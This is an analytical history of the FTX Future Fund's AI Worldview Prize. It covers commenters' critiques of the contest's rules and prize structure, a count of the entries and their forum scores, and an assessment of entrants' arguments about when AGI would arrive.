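Linch Zhang's best guess was that the contest would fail because it lasted only three months, though he gave this explanation a probability below 50%. Most people have jobs or courses, and even those who could take a month off would need time to arrange it. Some ideas also need months of occasional thought, however many hours a person can spare. He thought the contest would suit people who already had a counterargument in mind or in draft and just needed a reason to finish it. If the best counterarguments did not exist yet, he thought people probably would not develop them in three months.

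When St. Jules asked how many hours a winning entry would take, Beckstead said he was very unsure. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, suggested that the Fund commit in advance to running the contest again if nobody won the largest prizes. This would have been a sensible precaution, since Beckstead's probabilities implied that the top prize for pessimists would most likely go unclaimed. Nobody from the Fund took up his suggestion in the thread.

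Other readers expected the Fund to miss people outside its own circle. The original rules accepted only posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and its two related sites. On 24 September, Leon Lang asked for a submission form as well, because some people might not want to be publicly associated with those communities. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, defended the requirement. He argued that the Fund might get hundreds or thousands of entries, and that votes and comments from knowledgeable readers would help it find the good ones and spot their flaws. Raveh answered that the experts on those sites mostly shared the Fund's views or were more pessimistic, so relying on them would bias the results. Lang then proposed that the Fund explain why it preferred forum posts and accept other entries through a private form.

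When Beckstead asked for criticism, he listed the restriction to three forums as a possible mistake. The Fund must therefore have added its form for work published elsewhere after that, very probably because of this discussion, though nobody from the Fund said so in the thread. Lang got only part of what he wanted, since the Fund would still link to each of these entries on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people seem to have used the form, as Balwit posted three outside entries on the forum.

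Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought parts of the announcement would predictably put outsiders off. It cited an essay by Karnofsky built around the acronym PASTA and a very long report by Cotra that existed as several Google Docs, and it used phrases like "all of this AI stuff". Another commenter, rgb, saw the superforecaster panel as a sign of good faith but pointed out that the Fund had not explained the word "superforecaster", which outsiders might assume FTX had made up. Raveh doubted that an explanation would help, since he did not believe anyone is reliably good at judging uncertain questions in fields they know nothing about.

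Several people suggested looking for entrants more actively. The commenter Ardenlk wanted the Fund to advertise in AI labs and universities, including some outside Britain and America, and to find judges who were comfortable with styles of argument other than that of analytic philosophy. Max Kearney proposed paying someone to identify the people most likely to have compelling arguments and invite them to dinner. Miller thought that famous judges might attract entrants whom money would not, and named Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic about AI risk. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for some judges who were less worried about AI than a typical effective altruist, because people find it hard to assess views very different from their own.

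A commenter called Finngoeslong thought the Fund should promise to read every entry, even if an intern only skimmed each one for ten minutes. Open Philanthropy had just run an essay contest, the Cause Exploration Prizes, and had committed to reading every entry. About half the winners had received almost no votes or comments, and forecasters had not expected them to win. Without that commitment, they might have gone unnoticed. This was good evidence against using popularity as a filter. Skimming a thousand essays for ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, a small expense for a fund offering millions of dollars in prizes.

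### Arguments that could not win

The Fund had written that it might be focusing on entirely the wrong part of the AI problem. Michael Dickens noticed within hours that an entrant who proved this would apparently win nothing. Someone who agreed with the Fund about AI but showed that another cause deserved the money more would apparently win nothing either.

Dickens also thought that entrants could change the Fund's spending more easily by arguing about tractability, meaning how much good a given amount of money can do. If an entrant convinces the Fund that misalignment risk is 1.5% rather than 15%, money spent on reducing the risk looks about a tenth as valuable. Showing that making AI safe will cost ten times as much, with the risk still at 15%, has the same effect. The first case requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost 12 to 1. Dickens's intuition was that the second would be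 much easier to make. He added that the comparison weakens if money is not the limiting factor, for instance if the Fund has enough money but its staff have too little time to choose the grants.

Beckstead thanked him and said the Fund wanted to start with something it could explain and judge cleanly, and might do more if the experiment went well. This is a reasonable defence of choosing probabilities, because they are easy to state and compare. The Fund could also have interpreted its rules loosely to reward other arguments, since the $50,000 prizes were for the analyses that most informed its "overall perspective on these issues". But $50,000 is a small reward compared with $1.5 million for an argument that would change the Fund's grants just as much.

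Another commenter, weeatquince, listed more arguments that were out of scope. One was that the danger depends mostly on whether great powers go to war, a view the commenter attributed to MacAskill, one of the five people behind the prize. Others were that long-range forecasts are too unreliable to guide decisions, and that longtermism is false. If the strongest arguments were all out of scope, the Fund might read the weaker ones, change nothing, conclude that prizes do not work and never pay for the arguments it needed.

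Noah Scales said he would compete only if he could write about the danger that AGI would concentrate power in a few hands. The Fund had named this as one of its two main worries about AI but had asked no question about it. David Johnston wanted prizes for work that changed the Fund's strategy. Someone who gives AI takeover a 50% chance because she has no idea either way learns nothing from that about what to do. If she instead gives the same 50% chance to the specific theory that more capable AI always ends in disaster unless its goals match human values very closely, she has a strong reason to halt AI development.

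Emrik, another commenter, worried that the money would draw people into forecasting when they could have been looking for solutions. But he pointed out that a cheap, working method of aligning AI would itself greatly reduce misalignment risk, so its inventor could have won a forecasting prize. Colbourn passed on Dickens's related point that if an entrant convinced the Fund that the risk was high, the Fund would spend more on reducing it, and the risk would fall. Colbourn thought it would be much easier to argue for more than 35% if entrants could assume that efforts to prevent a catastrophe stayed at their current level.

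Grant Fleming found a problem for entrants who expected AGI to come late. He thought one of the better arguments for late AGI was that deep learning lacks some essential component that researchers are ignoring or consider too hard. An entrant making this argument would have to say what the component is, but that could count as dangerous advice on how to build AGI, and the Fund had promised to pay nothing for work it would rather nobody had published. Entrants could submit such essays privately, but that would not help if the Fund considered even private work too dangerous to reward.

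### Should the Fund have paid by the bit?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, disliked the prize thresholds. If two entries together moved Beckstead past a threshold, the Fund would pay either only the second author or neither. Two good entries pointing in opposite directions might cancel out and earn nothing. Most people would also rather have a certain $50,000 than a 10% chance of $500,000. And an author who knew of evidence on both sides had a reason to leave one side out. The Fund could address some of these problems by splitting prizes and paying intermediate sums, but only at its discretion.

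Sempere proposed paying a fixed amount for each bit by which an entry moved Beckstead's beliefs. A bit here is the amount of evidence that doubles or halves the odds, so a fourfold change in the odds is two bits and an eightfold change is three.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, replied that small shifts are worth much less to a funder than this suggests. He argued that the value grows with the square of the shift, so an entry that moves someone a tenth of the way to a threshold should have only about a hundredth of the value of one that moves them the whole way. In his example, a funder gives early and late AGI a 50% chance each and divides her money equally between projects that would help in one case or the other. If she then moves to 51% for early AGI, she transfers 1% of her money, and he estimated that this money does about 1% more good. The overall gain is 1% of 1%, or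 one part in ten thousand. If she moves by ten points instead, she transfers 10% of her money and improves its use by about 10%, for a gain of one part in a hundred.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the example assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the money spent on a project adds the same amount of good. On that assumption, a funder who moves from an old credence p to a new credence q, and changes her spending to match, expects to gain

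q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a small shift d away from 50%, this is about 2d², or 0.0002 for a one-percentage-point shift and 0.02 for a ten-point shift. Both values are twice Cotton-Barratt's rough figures, but the second is still a hundred times the first. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt both thought the square rule would also hold for small shifts under other assumptions.

The table compares the two proposals with the Fund's prizes for misalignment risk. The last column applies the formula to a funder who divides her money 15 to 85 between the possibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe.

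| Credence moves from 15% to | Prize | Bits of evidence | Prize per bit | Value to the funder (7% = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $500,000 | 1.2 | $407,000 | 1 |
| 35% | $500,000 | 1.6 | $311,000 | 4 |
| 3% | $1.5 million | 2.5 | $597,000 | 2.6 |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 4.1 | $367,000 | 30 |

The Fund's prizes were already fairly close to a fixed rate per bit, except for small shifts, which had no guaranteed prize. They were much further from Cotton-Barratt's rule, under which an essay that moved Beckstead to 75% would have been worth thirty times as much as one that moved him to 7%. The Fund offered only three times as much. No real funder divides its money as neatly as the rule does, but the details would have to change a great deal to close that gap. Pessimists needed the strongest evidence to win, and by Cotton-Barratt's rule they were also the most underpaid.

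Finnveden added that other people may value small shifts in the funder's credence much more than the funder does. Suppose someone is confident that the right credence is 60%, while the funder is at 50%. By his estimate, her first percentage point of movement towards 60% does about 18 times as much good as her last, because it corrects her worst spending. She can't value the shifts this way because she doesn't know that he is right.

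Sempere accepted that large shifts might be far more valuable, but he thought that what the Fund should pay for was a separate question from what it valued. Entrants would have less reason to game the rules if it paid for information rather than for changing minds. Cotton-Barratt had already suggested a way to combine the two ideas. The Fund could first assess how far all the entries together had shifted its views, set the total prize money by the value of that shift, and then divide the money according to each entry's contribution. This would have resolved most of Sempere's objections while still paying much more for large changes, but entrants could not have known in advance how much a particular shift would earn.

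Jay Bailey was more concerned about how the money would affect the entrants, since someone who could earn $500,000 by disagreeing with the Fund might honestly come to disagree. He advised people to write down their own probabilities before looking at the Fund's. To help them do this, he posted the three questions without the Fund's numbers.

None of these schemes rewarded an entry that left Beckstead's probability at 15% but made him more confident in it. A commenter called Pablo argued that such an entry could still change the Fund's decisions. If Beckstead expected his beliefs to change less in future, he would have less reason to hold money back from grants now or to run contests like this one. Beckstead thought the comment reasonable but preferred to keep the rules simple and let the best opposing arguments test his views. Someone who had carefully checked Carlsmith's premises and found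 them sound therefore had little to win apart from the $200,000 reference prize.

### Does a 20% chance of AGI mean anything?

All these schemes rely on Beckstead's credences being precise enough to measure. Raveh had seen people online call it nonsensical to assign probabilities to such poorly defined events. He agreed that some cases would be ambiguous even in hindsight, such as a dictatorship that seemed likely to last forever.

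Beckstead gave his fullest answer to this kind of doubt on the blog of Trevor Klee, who had entered the contest with an essay about how public and military reactions might delay AGI. Klee could not see how anyone could give an exact probability for AGI by 2043. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) bases its subjective probabilities on detailed climate models and a mass of evidence, but Beckstead had nothing comparable.

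Beckstead agreed that his numbers were less scientific than the IPCC's and said he thought of the exercise as "thoughtfully explaining your bets", not as science. He thought hardly anyone would qualify to have an opinion about AGI if that required the IPCC's standard of evidence. He compared the problem to valuing Helion Energy, a company with no revenue that was trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. An investor could estimate the size of the market, the chances that Helion's electricity would be cheap enough and that regulators would approve it, and the share of the market it would win if it succeeded first. Models of the future of fusion are much worse than models of the climate, but the investor would still be willing to buy at some prices and sell at others.

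This is a good answer to the claim that such numbers are meaningless. The Fund had to decide how much to spend on AI, and any decision would imply that some probabilities were more reasonable than others. But Beckstead also mentioned prices in between, at which he would neither buy nor sell. That makes his credence a range, much as Hájek and Strasser had recommended, whereas the contest treated it as a single point. He might, for instance, have bet on AGI by 2043 at 15% and against it at 25%. An entry could then have changed his betting considerably without anyone being able to tell whether his credence had fallen to 10% or 12%, a difference that could have decided who won $500,000.

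Klee replied that investors rely on rough estimates because they have to move quickly and few people can see the relevant information. The Fund, by contrast, had at least $1.5 million and, in his view, twenty years. He suggested hiring twenty postdoctoral researchers for six months to give the subject a sound basis. (The top prize would have paid each of them at a rate of $150,000 a year.) They could gather the assumptions people were already making and build a model that anyone could run, and would not need to make predictions themselves.

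Beckstead did not think time and secrecy explained the difference. He thought that analysts with a full year and all of Helion's private information would still produce work far less rigorous than the IPCC's and probably not much more convincing than the reports he had cited. He did not believe twenty postdocs could do what Klee hoped. If he had, the Fund would have hired them, but it might still fund a serious proposal despite his doubts.

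Beckstead was probably right that six months was too short for any team to make AGI forecasts as reliable as climate science. Klee's smaller request was more practical, and Beckstead did not really answer it. With a shared model, entrants could have seen which of Beckstead's assumptions produced his 20% and how far that number would move if they changed one, though they still could not have learned when AGI would arrive. Habryka and Stein-Perlman had been asking for much the same thing.

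Klee also doubted that the Fund was paying for the right kind of work. He said people already enjoyed writing long posts about when AGI would come, and he would have written his own for nothing, or for a far smaller prize. He thought people needed to be paid for the tedious job of agreeing on assumptions and building a model. Beckstead answered that the contest would test this. If the Fund learned no more about AI in these three months than in any other three, that would be evidence that it had not needed a prize to motivate people.

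## Who entered, and did the money produce new work?

The Future Fund never published the number of entries, but its rules asked entrants who posted on the forums to add a "Future Fund worldview prize" tag, which allows a rough count. The tag has 43 posts by 28 authors or teams on LessWrong, and 24 posts on the EA Forum. Five of the EA Forum posts are not entries: the Fund's announcement, two notices about Open Philanthropy's later contest, a question about whether anyone would replace the prize money, and an essay criticising the contest. Another ten are also on LessWrong. The remaining nine bring the total to 52 posts by 36 authors or teams.

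Two of the 52 could not have won. One, by someone called Eris Discordia, appeared two days before the announcement, and the other, by Ted Sanders, appeared in June 2023, more than five months after the deadline. Pasha Kamyshev split one argument into six parts and a writer called sstich split one into two, so each series is better counted as a single entry. That leaves about 44 entries by 34 authors or teams, with 35 of the entries posted before the Fund's staff resigned on 10 November.

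A tag is also imperfect evidence that the author meant to compete. According to LessWrong's tag history, someone else tagged the essay by computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, which came out twelve days after the resignations. The count also excludes untagged entries, anything people sent confidentially because they thought it dangerous to publish, and essays that the Fund had received through its form for outside work but not yet posted.

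The Fund posted three of those. Ketan Ramakrishnan put them on the EA Forum within 15 minutes of each other on 5 November, five days before he resigned. Trevor Klee's essay described how a public backlash might delay AGI. Babu's *AI predictions* forecast a surge in models built for narrow tasks, and Jilk's (2022) *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* proposed raising an AGI much like a human child. The site listed all five organisers as the authors, which is why the essays also appear among Balwit's posts. A reader called harfe found it misleading to see the names of famous people on an essay they had not written. The EA Forum's list shows no later submissions from the form.

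Other entries were still unfinished at the time of the resignations. Three days later, Arel (2022) wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* that he had spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more on his essay. Geoffrey Miller replied that he had also put quite a bit of time into a draft. A commenter called Jotto had been struggling to finish a forecasting essay.

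### Which probabilities did they attack?

The table roughly classifies the 34 authors and teams by their posts' titles, or by the text where a title is unclear. The last column gives the most points any post in the group received on either LessWrong or the EA Forum.

| Main argument | Authors or teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come sooner than the Fund thinks | 4 | 337 |
| AGI will come later, or never | 6 | 13 |
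| Misalignment risk is lower | 8 | 371 |
| Misalignment risk is higher | 2 | 208 |
| Something else, or no clear direction | 14 | 34 |

Fourteen of the twenty entries with a clear direction argued that the Fund should worry less about AGI or expect it later. This is surprising because the contest was held largely on forums where many readers thought the Fund was too optimistic. In September, Greg Colbourn had hoped for entries from eight well-known writers on AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Joseph Carlsmith. None of the eight is on either list, and neither are Oliver Habryka and Zach Stein-Perlman, who had complained that they did not know Beckstead's cruxes.

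The last group is large because many people wanted to discuss something the Fund had not asked about. Kamyshev wrote about threats to civilisation such as behavioural modification and bioweapons, and User_Luke wrote about the unequal distribution of AI resources. Jilk argued that well-aligned AGI might be humanity's only protection against nuclear war and engineered diseases, so its risks should be judged together with theirs.

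### What the votes measured

LessWrong readers gave five posts more than 100 points. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace, got 371, and *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, by an author known as porby, got 337. The others were by Steven Byrnes (208), Jacob Cannell (138), and Barak and Edelman (134). No other eligible post got more than 15. The median for the whole list was 2 points. Eighteen posts scored zero or less, and seven of those had no comments.

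Favourites on the EA Forum included Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6% and got 111 points. Marius Hobbhahn's argument for earlier AGI got 85, and Toby Pilditch's long analysis of existential risk got 34.

The scores depended heavily on where an essay appeared. Porby's essay had 337 points on LessWrong and 14 on the EA Forum. A writer called cveres, who doubted that AGI was coming, posted five pieces on both sites in October. Their combined score was −43 on LessWrong and +20 on the EA Forum. Three of the five were longer on the EA Forum, which may have helped. Six of the ten posts that appeared on both sites had negative scores on LessWrong, and none did on the EA Forum.

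The scores only partly support Guy Raveh's warning that relying on forum readers would skew the results towards the Fund's views or gloomier ones. Grace's essay attacked the standard argument for catastrophe and still came first. But six authors argued that AGI was far off or impossible, and their highest-scoring post got 13 points. Readers may have been biased against that conclusion, or these essays may have been worse. We can't tell which from the votes, because people vote for posts that are clear, interesting or new to them, whether or not the posts changed their minds. Competitors also had a reason to vote dishonestly. In a comment on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, Miller had pointed out that entrants might vote down rivals' essays and that friends might vote up an author's essay.

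This would have mattered if the contest had continued, because the superforecaster panel, which the Fund had set up partly to reassure sceptics, was to see only popular or nominated entries. If the Fund had sent the panel every eligible essay with more than 30 points on either forum, it would have sent eight. None of them argued for later AGI, so one that did would have needed a nomination to reach the panel.

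Later readers have hardly changed the ranking. LessWrong has since shown Grace's essay at 385 points and porby's at 344.

Prediction markets are even weaker evidence of merit. Accrue's *Benthamite*, a page listing the markets that one Manifold user created, includes a market on whether Bates's essay would win a Worldview Prize. It attracted ten traders and is shown as resolved at 2%. The essay's estimate was below the Fund's 3% threshold for $1.5 million, but no essay had much chance of winning once FTX was bankrupt, so the 2% is almost no evidence of what traders thought of this one. Within half an hour of Arel's question, another user set up a market on whether a new funder would replace the prize.

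### Would people have written anyway?

The clearest testimony that the prize produced new work comes from porby, in the comments on Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). Stein-Perlman had written there that he doubted such contests added much good work beyond what people would have done anyway, directed people to better topics, distributed money well, or had many other benefits.

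Porby answered that his time on the essay was "strictly additive". He had a grant for part-time work on AI safety and still did all of that work, so the essay displaced only a week of business unrelated to AI. He thought it extremely unlikely that he would have written it without the prize or some other financial incentive. This is one person's account of himself, but his essay was one of the two most popular entries. Emrik (2022) worried in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* that the money would pull people away from more useful work, and Porby's case is a counterexample.

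Porby published five days after the announcement, which fits Linch Zhang's prediction that the contest would suit people who already had an argument in mind. In such cases a prize may only get people to write down ideas they already had, but a funder can't make much use of those ideas until they are written down.

Klee, by contrast, had told Beckstead that he would have written his essay for nothing or for a much smaller prize. In *AGI timelines*, he also called the prize money "way too big", but said that as long as it was on offer he could use it for his pharmaceutical work or his rent. He did not expect to win. Jilk considered competing seriously but decided that he could not spare the effort to defend his views in full, so he sent a short summary without aiming for a prize. The contest did prompt him to write, but apparently because he had found an audience that said it wanted criticism.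 Jotto intended to finish his essay with or without a prize, though he said that money would help him decide where to put his effort.

Grace and Byrnes were already working on AI risk and had reasons to write about it without being paid by the Fund. If their essays would have appeared anyway, the prize was responsible for only part of the best work under its tag.

The contest was probably drawing out work that people would not otherwise have posted just then, judging by the dates of the posts rather than people's accounts of their own motives. Eleven posts from the combined list appeared in the first ten days of November, and only two in the next ten. David Johnston labelled one of those two, posted the day after the resignations, an aborted work in progress. Even without Ramakrishnan's three cross-posts, the number fell from eight to two, when it should have been rising ahead of the December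 deadline.

It is harder to say that the money was responsible. The entrants lost their prize and their most important reader on the same day, and those who kept writing had less reason to tag their work for a contest that seemed to be over. Seven more posts appeared between 22 November and 24 December, after Schukraft had announced that Open Philanthropy would run its own contest, which is about a quarter of the rate before the collapse. But the new contest would not open until 2023, so entrants had no need to hurry.

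Prizes may draw the most additional work from part-time researchers. Dan Oblinger guessed that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, there were ten qualified people with ideas who would never get it, and that prizes could pay for their contributions cheaply. Porby, who had a part-time grant, roughly fits that description. Oblinger thought the Fund had made things harder for such people by accepting only unpublished work, because people with little time need to develop ideas slowly and get feedback on them. Porby had noticed a related problem with another prize, which gave him a reason to withhold information so his entry would seem more original. He published the information anyway, but other researchers might not.

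Even the people who wanted a prize did not say it had to be this large. Porby's condition was some kind of financial incentive. Miller thought the $1.5 million prize was very unlikely to be won, and that the smaller prizes were the more realistic reason to write a good essay. He suggested that a new funder divide $1 million among thirteen winners, with $250,000 for the best. The Fund's guaranteed prizes came to $195,000, an average of about $4,400 for each of the 44 known entries, which is decent pay for a week's writing. Open Philanthropy offered only slightly more, a total of $225,000, and received 135 submissions. The comparison is unfair to the Future Fund, because Open Philanthropy's count included private entries and its contest ran to the end, but it does not suggest that a seven-figure top prize was needed to attract entries.

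## What did the entries say about when AGI would arrive?

The most popular essay arguing for earlier dates was porby's *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2030. The line Beckstead had described implied a chance of about 7% by then. Moving from 7% to 50% takes evidence that is about 13 times as likely if AGI arrives by that date as if it doesn't.

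In porby's words, people had "already captured way too much of intelligence with way too little effort", and he expected them to capture much more with little further effort. His main evidence was how much language models could do despite the limits of their design. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment by passing the text so far through a fixed series of 96 layers, so it takes the same number of steps per fragment whether the question is hard or easy. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next.

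This explains some of GPT-3's failures. Long division, as schools teach it, takes a round of work for every digit, and each round needs the remainder from the one before. GPT-3 could memorise some answers, and more training could teach it to fit a few rounds into a single pass, but it would still fail on longer numbers. A person who had to answer immediately, without pencil and paper, would fail in much the same way, and that wouldn't show she was incapable of arithmetic. Porby found it alarming that such a restricted design could already write passable prose and code.

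He also thought that hardware had a long way to go and that the field was immature. Researchers were still finding large improvements in basic things. Earlier in 2022, for example, Google's DeepMind had shown that a model less than half the size of GPT-3 could beat it after training on more than four times as much text.

The weak point in porby's case is the phrase "way too much of intelligence". Nobody can measure what share of intelligence GPT-3 had captured, so a reader who thought the share was tiny could accept everything he wrote about transformers and still expect AGI in 2080. His median date for AGI is still four years away, but he was right about the single pass. In 2024 OpenAI began selling models trained to reason at length in writing before they answered. Other developers followed, and much of the later improvement in mathematics and programming came from this change.

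### Counting the computation in a lifetime

Jacob Cannell gave AGI a 75% chance by 2032, compared with the roughly 10% implied by Beckstead's line. His *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* multiplied the computation a system performs at each step of its training by the number of steps, counting an animal's life as its training. Cannell argued that this product explains most of the difference in ability between the best systems, whether evolution or engineers produced them. He calculated it for eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks.

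| System | Operations in training or lifetime |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Google's PaLM had already come within a factor of four of the bottom row. Cannell extrapolated the growth of training runs and concluded that AI would match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and humans between 2026 and 2032. He accepted that AGI might need new algorithms as well as more computation, but he thought these would follow soon after the hardware, because ideas were easy to come up with and the hardware to test them was expensive. He estimated that Nvidia's next chip could perform a human lifetime's computation in under 1,000 chip-years,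 for a few tens of millions of dollars.

Matching the brain's computation would not be enough for AGI if the human brain had some unique mechanism. Cannell thought this unlikely because the human brain has the same main parts as other mammals' brains and looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up. Evolution also had little time to invent anything major after our ancestors split from the other apes. In his account, humans became more capable than other animals because larger brains and longer childhoods let them pass on knowledge through language, so each person could learn from earlier generations.

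Readers mostly questioned Cannell's ranking of the systems. He had originally written that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained humans. An organiser of a Minecraft AI competition told him this was badly wrong, and he changed it to say that VPT could craft diamond tools. The organiser also rated VPT well below a cat, because the real world is much more varied than a game. This is a serious problem for the model, because a forecaster who decides for himself which animal a program resembles can make almost any ordering fit. Cannell's comparisons of vision and language were stronger, because researchers had found that artificial networks and the matching parts of the brain represent images and sentences in similar ways.

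The human row of Cannell's table has since been partly tested. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice his figure for a human lifetime. GPT-4 could not do most human jobs, so that much computation did not produce AGI by itself. This doesn't refute Cannell, who had allowed for software to lag behind hardware, but it means that his forecast depends on the length of the lag, which his table doesn't give. His window for human-level AI opened in 2026 and has six years left. Cannell seems to think that AGI has already arrived, at least in some sense, though by a much lower standard than the prize's. In a later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he wrote of "the AGI we actually have" and said it reproduces human biases because developers train it on human thoughts.

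Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) accepted Cotra's framework and changed its inputs. The post appeared on 16 November, six days after the Fund's staff resigned, and Hobbhahn said that it "would have been" an entry for the prize. He argued that Cotra's 2020 report gave too little weight to short timelines, and that many plausible arguments for them did not appear in any public model. He said that he had listed his disagreements before working out what dates they implied, and that he would have argued for later dates if the disagreements had supported them.

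Later events have supported Hobbhahn's view that Cotra's forecast was too late. Her figure for algorithmic progress was too low, and Astral Codex Ten found that a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible and that most current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In December 2023 Hobbhahn added a note to his post saying that even his aggressive scenario had been too slow and that his median estimate was now 2030 or earlier. This shows how quickly a well-informed forecaster changed his mind, but he could still be wrong about the date.

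### Could deep learning get there at all?

The writer cveres thought all such extrapolation was a mistake, and quoted porby's line about capturing intelligence as an eloquent example. People had reasoned the same way around 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider observed that a computer program was proving geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students. The US Air Force expected machines to do militarily important thinking on their own by 1980.

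Cveres's main argument was that the systems researchers were building could not lead to AGI, even though optimists consider deep learning a better method than anything available in 1960. In the 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system that manipulates symbols according to rules is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held that deep learning could do without this hypothesis. Cveres disagreed, because some human thought appears to use variables, grammar and step-by-step procedures, as a computer program does, and deep learning had not shown otherwise. Cveres thought AGI might arrive in 500 years, through advances nobody can yet imagine, but that for the foreseeable future AI would not get beyond recognising patterns, however much money people spent.

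Cveres argued that hardly anyone was trying to build neural networks with complex symbolic abilities, but did not claim that AGI was impossible or that neural networks could never handle symbols. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that neural networks can carry out logical operations.

That concession leaves a gap in the argument. If a network can manipulate symbols, it might learn to do so in training without anyone building in that ability, and cveres offered no proof that it would not. One reader objected that research organisations were not committed to a single method and would try others if deep learning stalled. A network can also use outside aids. It can write out its working and read the symbols back, which helps with the limitation porby had discussed, or it can write a program for an ordinary computer to run.

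AI companies have since done both, and the forecast that AI would not get beyond pattern recognition was wrong. By late 2026 AI systems were writing large computer programs and formal mathematical proofs, in which every line has to follow exact rules for handling symbols. Cveres overestimated how hard it would be for deep learning to acquire symbols, though Newell and Simon may still have been right that intelligence needs them.

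### Would people let it happen?

Trevor Klee argued that society would stop AGI even if engineers could build it. He expected that before AGI arrived, either an AI accident would turn many people against the technology, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in the United States had done for nuclear power, or governments would decide that AI was a military matter and take control of it. He concluded that Beckstead's 20% probability of AGI by 2043 should fall below 2%.

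A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation, though not for the Future Fund, asked Klee what probabilities this required. Suppose *a* is the probability that such an incident happens before AGI, and *b* is the probability that the incident then keeps AGI from arriving by 2043. Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI then becomes 20% × (1 − *ab*). For this to be 2%, *ab* has to be 90%, so *a* and *b* must both be about 95%. Klee agreed that this was his position, as long as Beckstead's 20% did not already allow for such incidents. If it did, *a* and *b* would need to be higher. For example, if the 20% already included a one in five chance that society would block AGI, Beckstead's estimate without any interference would be 25%, and *a* and *b* would both have to be about 96%.

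An incident seems much more likely to happen than to have so large an effect. Beckstead spread his 20% fairly evenly over twenty years, so on average a reaction would have to delay AGI by about ten years to push it past 2043. It would also have to do this almost everywhere. After Three Mile Island, American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors, but France kept building them. Military control could even make AGI arrive sooner, as the Manhattan Project did with the atomic bomb.

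Klee could have won $500,000 with a weaker claim, because cutting 20% to 10% requires *a* and *b* to be only about 71% each. Geoffrey Miller, who was working on a related essay, agreed with Klee that AI researchers were naive about a backlash. He expected many uses of narrow AI to disgust or frighten people long before AGI, with different uses offending different groups, such as Brooklyn hipsters and Iranian mullahs. Four years later, AI has many opponents, but no public or military reaction has stopped companies in the United States or China from building more capable systems.

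### Ten steps to 0.4%

The most detailed case for late AGI came out after the prize had collapsed. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) for Open Philanthropy's contest, but the paper addresses Beckstead's question about 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders, a semiconductor physicist who had won several forecasting prizes, was an engineer at OpenAI.

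They broke the arrival of AGI into ten events and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
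| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

In the regulation row, they gave a 30% chance that regulation would keep AGI from arriving by 2043, a third of the probability that Klee's argument needed for social reactions. Without the last five rows, their estimate would still have been only about 1%, so their case depends mainly on learning and cost.

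The learning problem is that people acquire skills one attempt after another. An AI chef that adjusts a soufflé recipe after each attempt cannot get through a hundred attempts faster than a human chef, however fast its chips are. If AGI had to learn as people do, over twenty or thirty years, a breakthrough shortly before 2043 would not produce AI chemists and lawyers until about 2073. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw possible solutions, such as realistic simulations, vast collections of recordings of people at work, or many machines that share what they learn, but they doubted any would work well enough across a whole economy in time.

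To estimate the running cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with Cotra's figure for the brain's speed, about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly one operation each time a synapse (a junction between neurons) passes on a signal. They multiplied this by about 1,000, because other researchers had needed around 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the behaviour of one real neuron, and by another 100, because a neuron is always computing whether to fire and could fire about 100 times a second, even though it usually fires about once. That put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. At $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip doing 10^15 useful operations a second, a machine of that speed would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run.

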